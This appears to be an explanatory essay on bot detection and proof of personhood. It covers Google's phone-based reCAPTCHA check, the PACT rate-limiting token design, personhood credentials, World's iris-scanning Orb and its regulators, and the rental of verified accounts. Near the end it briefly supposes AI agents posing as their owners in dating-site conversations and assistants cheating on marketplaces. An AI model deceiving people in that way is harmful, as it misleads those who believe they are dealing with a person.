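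Google's Web Environment Integrity would have attested to the browser as well as the device and operating system. Sites could have used it to admit only approved browsers, and Mozilla argued that this would have made it virtually impossible to launch a new browser. Google abandoned the plan in 2023. According to the blog rud.is, whose author works on internet-wide measurement, Google's browser team shelved it after objections filled the public issue tracker.

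In April 2026, Google introduced a different check that depends on phones. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a service that lets sites set rules for agents and recognises Web Bot Auth signatures. When an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the site can also require a person to scan a QR code with a phone. Google says it designed this challenge to make automated fraud "economically unviable". Existing reCAPTCHA customers automatically became Fraud Defense customers.

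On Android, the phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services, Google's layer of system software. Heise's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* warned that this could cause trouble for people who use versions of Android without Google's software, such as LineageOS and /e/OS, often to avoid sending Google data. A free substitute called microG might work, and /e/OS includes it. LineageOS's developers refuse to include it because microG needs the system to accept a false software signature, which can be a security risk.

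Google describes the phone check as experimental and offers visual and audio challenges to anyone who cannot complete it. For now, people without a suitable phone can still get through, but so can a bot that chooses the visual challenge. Removing the alternatives would keep bots from avoiding the phone check, but it would also shut out people without a suitable phone. Google could instead make the alternatives harder for suspicious visitors, though that would also affect many people who browse privately.

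Whether requiring a phone makes fraud unprofitable also depends on how often each phone can pass. Suppose an attacker buys a used phone for $50 and runs it for a year. At 20 passes a day, each pass costs about 0.7 cents, roughly six times the 0.11 cents for a pass by a human solver. At 2,000 passes a day, each costs less than 0.01 cents. Without a strict limit on passes per device, a rack of phones could therefore be cheaper than hired workers.

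### PACT

Mozilla agrees with Apple and Google that a rate limit must depend on something scarce, because otherwise an attacker can keep creating new identities. But it argues that a phone number, a paid subscription or even a well-kept free account could work as well as hardware. This idea is the basis of Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Google's and Mozilla's engineers were already discussing in a World Wide Web Consortium group in December 2025. Cloudflare announced the project with Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on 22 June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). The online shopping company Shopify also backs it.

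In *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, Mozilla gives the example of a VPN, a service that sends its customers' traffic through shared servers. Many sites block VPNs because abusers use them too. Under PACT, the VPN company could act as an Anchor, a party that already has a relationship with the user and can vouch for them. It would give each subscriber's browser a small supply of Endorsements.

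When the subscriber first visits a shop, the browser sends an Endorsement to the shop's Moderator, which manages the rate limit and may be the shop itself or an outside service. The browser proves that the Endorsement comes from one of the Anchors the Moderator trusts, without revealing which one. In return, it receives a Credential with a hidden balance, which the Moderator can raise or lower as the visitor behaves well or badly.

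On each visit, the site learns only whether the visitor has a valid Credential and is within the limit, which is about one bit of information. The Credential does not reveal the balance, the Anchor or whether the same person came yesterday. A site can use only one Moderator, because a visitor's combination of Credentials from several Moderators could identify them. With the Anchor hidden, the Moderator cannot give a paying subscriber a larger first allowance than someone with a free account, so it has to set everyone's first allowance to suit the weakest Anchor it accepts.

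An AI agent could use its user's Credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. The agent's operator could also act as an Anchor and vouch for its own agents, leaving each Moderator to decide whether to trust that operator. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) note in the design's technical draft, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, that a site cannot tell from a shared Credential whether the user or the agent is present. That is fine for a shop that wants orders from either, but it doesn't help a publisher that objects to agents because they don't look at ads.

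Critics expect people to sell their tokens. rud.is argued that anything a visitor can earn on one site and use on another will attract brokers and token farms. Schlesinger and colleagues limit what a buyer gets. A Moderator accepts each Endorsement only once, and a Credential works for one request at a time, so a seller cannot give copies to a thousand customers. If an abuser can make X requests before losing a Credential and holds E Endorsements, the total is

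X × E

An abuser with 20 Endorsements, each good for 50 requests, gets 1,000 requests. At five cents per Endorsement, each request costs 0.1 cents. PACT would therefore make abuse cost money, as CAPTCHAs do, and a site could raise the cost per request by cutting off bad visitors sooner. The cost also depends on the Anchors. Gmail accounts once sold for $8 per 1,000, so Endorsements based on free accounts could be very cheap. Someone with accounts at ten Anchors could collect Endorsements from all of them, because PACT, unlike a personhood credential, has no per-person limit.

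According to rud.is, these weaknesses will push Anchors towards attested hardware, because they need something stable to count against when they limit each user's supply. Mozilla's design also lets an Anchor count against the account or subscription it already manages, so hardware is not the only way to address resale. Anchors may still be tempted to use it if people resell Endorsements from free accounts in large numbers.

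Deciding who may issue Endorsements is harder. rud.is predicts that power will concentrate in a few large companies, because they already have accounts for most users and would profit from vouching for them. Mozilla replies that any site can be an Anchor and that each Moderator chooses which Anchors to trust. To choose well, a Moderator needs to know which Anchors vouch for abusers, but PACT deliberately hides this in individual cases. Mozilla proposes collecting encrypted reports that reveal only an overall score for each Anchor. It acknowledges that without good information, sites would choose cautiously, which could create new gatekeepers. The July draft's section on this feedback contained only a note to discuss it later. Schlesinger and colleagues also concede that large Moderators will have an advantage, because they see more of each visitor's behaviour.

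The most difficult objection is that an optional token may become compulsory without anyone deciding to make it so. The blog rud.is argued that as more visitors carry tokens, sites will treat those without one as a little more suspicious. Each site has good reason to do this, but together they could exclude archive crawlers, security researchers, users of the anonymity network Tor and people with unusual browsers. The blog called for a commitment that sites will never penalise visitors for lacking a token.

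Mozilla answers that people without an Endorsement could still get a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA, creating an account or logging in, so they would be no worse off than today. That is true only while sites keep offering those options. As agents get better at CAPTCHAs, sites have more reason to drop them and require a login or an Endorsement instead.

Cloudflare accepts that a system for proving one fact about visitors can grow to demand others, such as whether they have an Apple or Google account. As a test, it proposes that anyone in the world should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. If attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, Cloudflare says, "we should stop." No one could make every site meet that test. Cloudflare's stronger argument is that sites already block VPNs and require logins, so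 the realistic alternative to anonymous proof may be more identification.

Sites and browsers have not yet been able to test these predictions. *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reported on 31 July that PACT was not live. Earlier that month, PACT's engineers had published the architecture draft and a companion, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), which sets out the cryptographic exchanges. The IETF created a mailing list for the work, but not a working group. The architecture draft has no formal standing as a standard and will expire on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

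## Proof of personhood: credentials, iris scans and their critics

PACT and device attestation tie rate limits to accounts and phones, but one person can have many of both. Proof of personhood ties those limits to the person instead. The term covers any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has not already enrolled, whatever browser, device or AI agent that person uses.

A one-per-person limit matters most where the number of responses can influence a decision. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on net neutrality. If the agency had accepted only one comment per verified person, whoever ran the bots would have needed the cooperation of nearly 18 million people to send as many. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and proposes a way to set such limits without asking people who they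 are.

### From enrolment to use

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two conditions. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder appears on each site under a different pseudonym, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link these pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

Suppose a government issues credentials to passport holders. It checks that an applicant has not had one before and sends the credential to the applicant's phone. When the holder joins a forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the phone holds a valid credential not yet used on that forum and reveals nothing else. The forum opens an account without learning the person's name, and the government doesn't learn that the person joined.

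If a forum bans an account, the credential used to open it cannot open another. Blind-signed tokens can't enforce such a ban, because a site cannot tell whether two tokens came from the same person. A forum could also allow each person three accounts without knowing which accounts share an owner. To limit theft and resale, credentials would expire or require the holder to re-authenticate periodically.

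Adler and colleagues expect personhood credentials to withstand AI for two reasons: AI systems cannot forge well-designed cryptography, and they cannot pass as people offline. The first reason assumes that particular schemes and key lengths are secure, and designers must replace them if someone finds a weakness. The second depends on how the issuer enrols people. A passport is good evidence because its holder once went through checks in person. A selfie with a passport is much weaker evidence, and Adler and colleagues warn that AI can already fake such a selfie.

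The paper also acknowledges many risks. About 850 million people have no official identity document. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and readers might dismiss anyone who posts without one. An issuer could secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Sites could trick users into uploading identity documents by pretending that a user's credential needs renewing.

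Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one becomes too powerful. This loosens the limit on accounts per person, since a site that accepts credentials from five issuers may give one person five accounts. They consider that acceptable because five accounts are far less useful for deception than five thousand. British Columbia already issues something similar to a personhood credential, but the largest system by far is private and scans people's eyes.

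### World and the Orb

World, formerly Worldcoin, was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, helped explain such systems to Adler's group, which included OpenAI staff, though the group's paper endorses no particular system. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain on which World builds, summarised the founders' case in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). The founders expect AI to create great wealth, but also to eliminate many jobs and make people hard to distinguish from bots. They conclude that everyone will need an income and a way to prove that they are human. World gives each verified person a regular supply of its own cryptocurrency, WLD.

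To enrol, a person installs an app, which creates a secret key and a matching public one. They then visit an Orb, a metal sphere with cameras, and show it a QR code containing the public key. The Orb photographs their face and irises and checks that a live person is in front of it. Software then measures the texture of each iris with a set of filters and converts the results into a string of bits called the iris code.

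Two scans of one eye never produce exactly the same code, so the system measures the share of bits that differ. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half their bits. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's white paper, reports that even heavy image noise changes fewer than a fifth of a code's bits. The Orb itself computes the code. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a server run by Tools for Humanity then compares it with the code of everyone already enrolled. If none is close enough to match, the person's public key is added to the list of verified people.

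The iris plays no part in signing in to an app afterwards. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin gave a simplified version of how this works. The phone holds a secret number s, and a public register holds H(s), where H is a hash function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The identifier for each app is

H(s, app name)

A zero-knowledge proof shows that this identifier and one of the entries in the register come from the same s, without revealing which entry. Each person has one fixed identifier per app, unrelated to their identifiers in other apps.

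In mid-2025, Buterin wrote that World ID had just over 10 million users, while the crypto news site DL News reported over 26 million for World. The larger number probably includes people who had the app but had never visited an Orb.

In October 2026, World expanded its offer to businesses with a tool for proving that participants in Zoom calls are not deepfakes and a proposal to put Orbs in clients' offices. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, pointed out that some of the first financial firms to try it, or their crypto arms, had also bought WLD. So their interest is weak evidence of demand from companies with no stake in the project. The same month, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries with three types of proof (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). One of them, Proof of Human, still requires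 an Orb.

*World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (PYMNTS, 2026) lists AI agents, organisations and consumers as intended users of World ID. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes banking tools that combine credentials, checks that a live person is present, and verification of agents. Linking agents to verified people could let a bank or shop confirm that a person is behind an agent and count ten agents with the same owner as one customer.

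### How many people an iris scan can tell apart

World has to compare each newcomer with everybody, so its error rate per comparison must be extremely low. Let p be the probability that two different people's codes match by accident. A newcomer avoids a false match with one enrolled person with probability 1 − p, and with all N of them with probability (1 − p)^N, if the comparisons are independent. The probability that the system wrongly refuses the newcomer is therefore

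1 − (1 − p)^N

World's white paper considers three values of p for a single eye: its own cautious early estimate for outdoor scans, a result published by John Daugman, the inventor of the iris code, and the result of a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. With 10 million people enrolled and Daugman's value of 0.00000011, the formula gives a 67% chance that a newcomer would be wrongly turned away as already enrolled.

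Scanning a second eye roughly doubles p if the system refuses anyone who matches on either eye. If it instead refuses only people who match the same enrolled person on both eyes, p falls to p², assuming that errors in the two eyes are independent.

| Estimate | p for one eye | Newcomers refused: either eye, 10 million enrolled | Newcomers refused: both eyes, 8 billion enrolled | Repeat enrolments missed: both eyes |
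|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's early estimate | 0.000001 | over 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Daugman | 0.00000011 | 89% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| NEC | 0.00000001 | 18% | 0.00008% | 8.8% |

The white paper therefore concludes that the either-eye rule fails at a few million users and that World must require a match on both eyes. It puts the performance of World's own algorithm close to Daugman's figures. At that rate, World would wrongly refuse nearly 400,000 people while enrolling 8 billion, compared with about 32 million at its early estimate.

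The last column shows the drawback of the both-eyes rule, which is that someone who tries to enrol twice now succeeds if the system fails to recognise either eye. NEC's algorithm almost never confuses strangers, but at the setting in the table it would let through about one repeat enrolment in 11. Daugman argues in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* that p should not be held fixed as a database grows. Operators can demand a closer match, and for iris codes a tiny adjustment greatly reduces false matches. Accidental errors therefore look manageable even at World's intended scale.

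Deliberate attacks are harder to quantify. In its white paper, World expects that "the Orb may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors" (quoted in *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024). Buterin wrote in a 2023 essay that a dishonest manufacturer could invent any number of people, because outsiders cannot verify what is inside an Orb. World's team proposed regular audits of the Orbs. Buterin suggested also recording which Orb approved each ID, so that World could cancel the IDs approved by a bad Orb.

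### What regulators objected to

Several governments have restricted World, mostly over how it obtained consent and whether people could withdraw it. In March 2024 Spain's data protection agency used an emergency power under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to stop World's scans for three months. The agency cited complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw consent. World challenged the order, but a Spanish court left it in force. World then agreed not to resume scanning before the end of the year unless Bavaria's regulator, which supervises its European operations, reached a decision first.

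In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator ordered World to give users a way to delete their data that met EU rules, get explicit consent for some of its processing, and erase some records collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, saying it had already deleted its old iris codes and moved to a system that splits each code into encrypted fragments held by separate organisations. It asked the court to decide whether such data counts as anonymous. If it does, the EU right to deletion no longer applies to that data.

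In January 2025, Brazil's regulator barred World from offering money or cryptocurrency for iris scans, arguing that payment can keep people from consenting freely, especially if they are poor. World said that it complied with Brazilian law, but the regulator rejected its appeal in March. In May, Kenya's High Court ruled that World had collected biometric data without an adequate impact assessment and had used payment to induce consent, and gave it seven days to delete the data. Later that year, the Philippines' privacy commission ordered World to stop collecting data, also citing payment. Thailand's regulator told it to delete the iris data of 1.2 million people.

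World could stop paying for scans, though it would probably enrol people more slowly. Deletion is harder to allow because it conflicts with the design. A person banned from a site could delete their iris record, enrol again without being recognised and return under a new identifier. Adler and colleagues recommend considering a right to be forgotten, but warn that making credentials easy to replace would weaken the limit of one per person. An issuer could keep just enough information to block a second enrolment, which is roughly how World uses its fragments. The Bavarian appeal concerns whether EU law permits that.

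### The danger of having only one identity

Buterin's 2023 essay compared World with the alternatives and found none clearly best. Systems that verify people by phone video are easy to join, but he expected AI fakes to defeat them within a year or two. In a social-graph system, existing members vouch for new ones. This requires no special hardware or central authority, but newcomers must already know a member, the system can expose who knows whom, and a rich, well-connected person can collect several identities. He rated World's Orb fairly high on privacy and fairly low on decentralisation.

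Government documents require no new hardware, and cryptography can hide the details on them. But relying on these documents excludes stateless people, gives an extra identity to anyone with two passports, and lets a hostile state issue documents for as many fake citizens as it likes. In 2023, Buterin advised combining methods, perhaps by using millions of biometric IDs to start a social graph.

By 2025 Buterin was more worried about the limit of one identity per person, however it is enforced. Today, someone can keep one account under their own name and another for opinions that might get them fired. If every site accepts only one identity per person and allows it only one account, they can no longer have the second. Zero-knowledge proofs do not solve this problem. They also do not help if an employer or a government makes someone reveal their secret number, which would expose all their accounts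 at once. Buterin noted that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public.

Charging for accounts would let people have several, but it would favour the rich. Buterin argues that someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes on a platform and gains ten times as much from each vote, so their total advantage is a hundredfold. He therefore proposed that N identities should cost N². If the first costs $1, ten cost $100 and a thousand cost $1 million. An ordinary person could afford a pseudonym or two, but a large network of fake accounts would be prohibitively expensive.

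No issuer can charge such a price unless it knows how many identities someone already has. As a practical substitute, Buterin proposes many kinds of ID, with none close to universal. Most people have a few, and each extra one takes more effort to get. IPTF, an Ethereum group, builds on this idea and cites Gitcoin Passport, which combines weak signals into one score.

Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, but with a known maximum number of identities per person. Buterin considers this dangerous because if everyone has five identities, an official can demand all five. Both positions are legitimate, but they suit different sites. A public consultation needs a firm limit because a few people posing as many would corrupt the result, while a discussion forum can tolerate some duplicate identities if that protects a dissident.

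*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, in which users can adopt new, unlinkable personas whenever they like and still face penalties for abuse, without anyone learning who they are. This would suit the forum better than the consultation, where one person could still pose as many people.

### Renting out a person

All these systems check that a person enrolled, but none can guarantee that the same person is using the credential now. In 2023 Buterin wrote that neither World nor the video-based Proof of Humanity was seeing many deepfakes. Attackers had little use for deepfakes because they could hire low-wage workers to sign up on their behalf.

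World tries to deter ID sales by letting sellers enrol again, which cancels the ID they sold. Buyers then have little reason to pay much for one. As Buterin pointed out, this doesn't stop rentals. Someone who rents out an ID for an afternoon has no reason to cancel it, and can rent it out again the next day.

The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 to give each person one vote and one reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Idena also locked a fifth of each member's earnings in the account. Withdrawing that money cancelled the account's verified status. Sellers had every reason to withdraw it straight after a sale, so buyers could not rely on the accounts they bought. Ohlhaver and colleagues found that between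 August 2019 and May 2022, the puzzles stopped bots from creating fake accounts and the locked earnings undermined the trade in accounts.

But "puppeteers" paid real people to solve Idena's puzzles and hand over control of their accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per session of about half an hour. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and about 48% of the rewards, and three of them controlled about 19% of accounts. Idena's founder and a holder of its tokens co-wrote the study, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate Idena's failure. Idena paid people just for being verified, which made renting accounts unusually attractive, but any credential that gives access to something valuable creates a similar incentive.

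Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets one credential open unlimited accounts, much as CAPTCHA-solving services did. Limiting the number of accounts per credential raises a farm's costs. If people rented out their credentials for $2 each and a site allowed one account per credential, a thousand accounts would cost $2,000, compared with about $1.10 for a thousand CAPTCHAs solved by hired workers. If the farm could use the same person on 100 sites, the cost per account would fall to two cents, still about 18 times the price of a solved CAPTCHA. The farm would also need another person each time a site banned an account, whereas a solving service can use the same worker all day.

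That may be enough to protect free trials or ticket sales. Votes are harder to protect because a few thousand could be worth a great deal. Buterin described voting systems that let people secretly replace a vote after selling it, so the buyer can't tell whether the sold vote counted. These systems fail if the buyer has controlled the seller's key since enrolment. One of his remedies is to have four randomly chosen local people supervise each registration, which would make such control harder to arrange but enrolment much slower.

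Many sites would welcome people lending their credentials to AI agents, even though this takes the same technical step as renting them to strangers. In one scenario from Adler and colleagues, people on an anonymous marketplace let assistants post listings and negotiate for them. The credential shows that each assistant has a real person behind it, but not what that person authorised. If an assistant cheats, the person behind it loses the right to use verified assistants. Adler and colleagues expect that agents will need a fuller system of verification, a problem that *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) addresses.

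A dating site has a different problem, because its members want to know that they are talking to a person. Someone can open an account with a genuine credential and then leave every conversation to an agent. The site could occasionally ask for a live face scan, but the owner could pass it and hand the account back to the agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that such a site look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours. The site would then need bot detection as well as proof of personhood.
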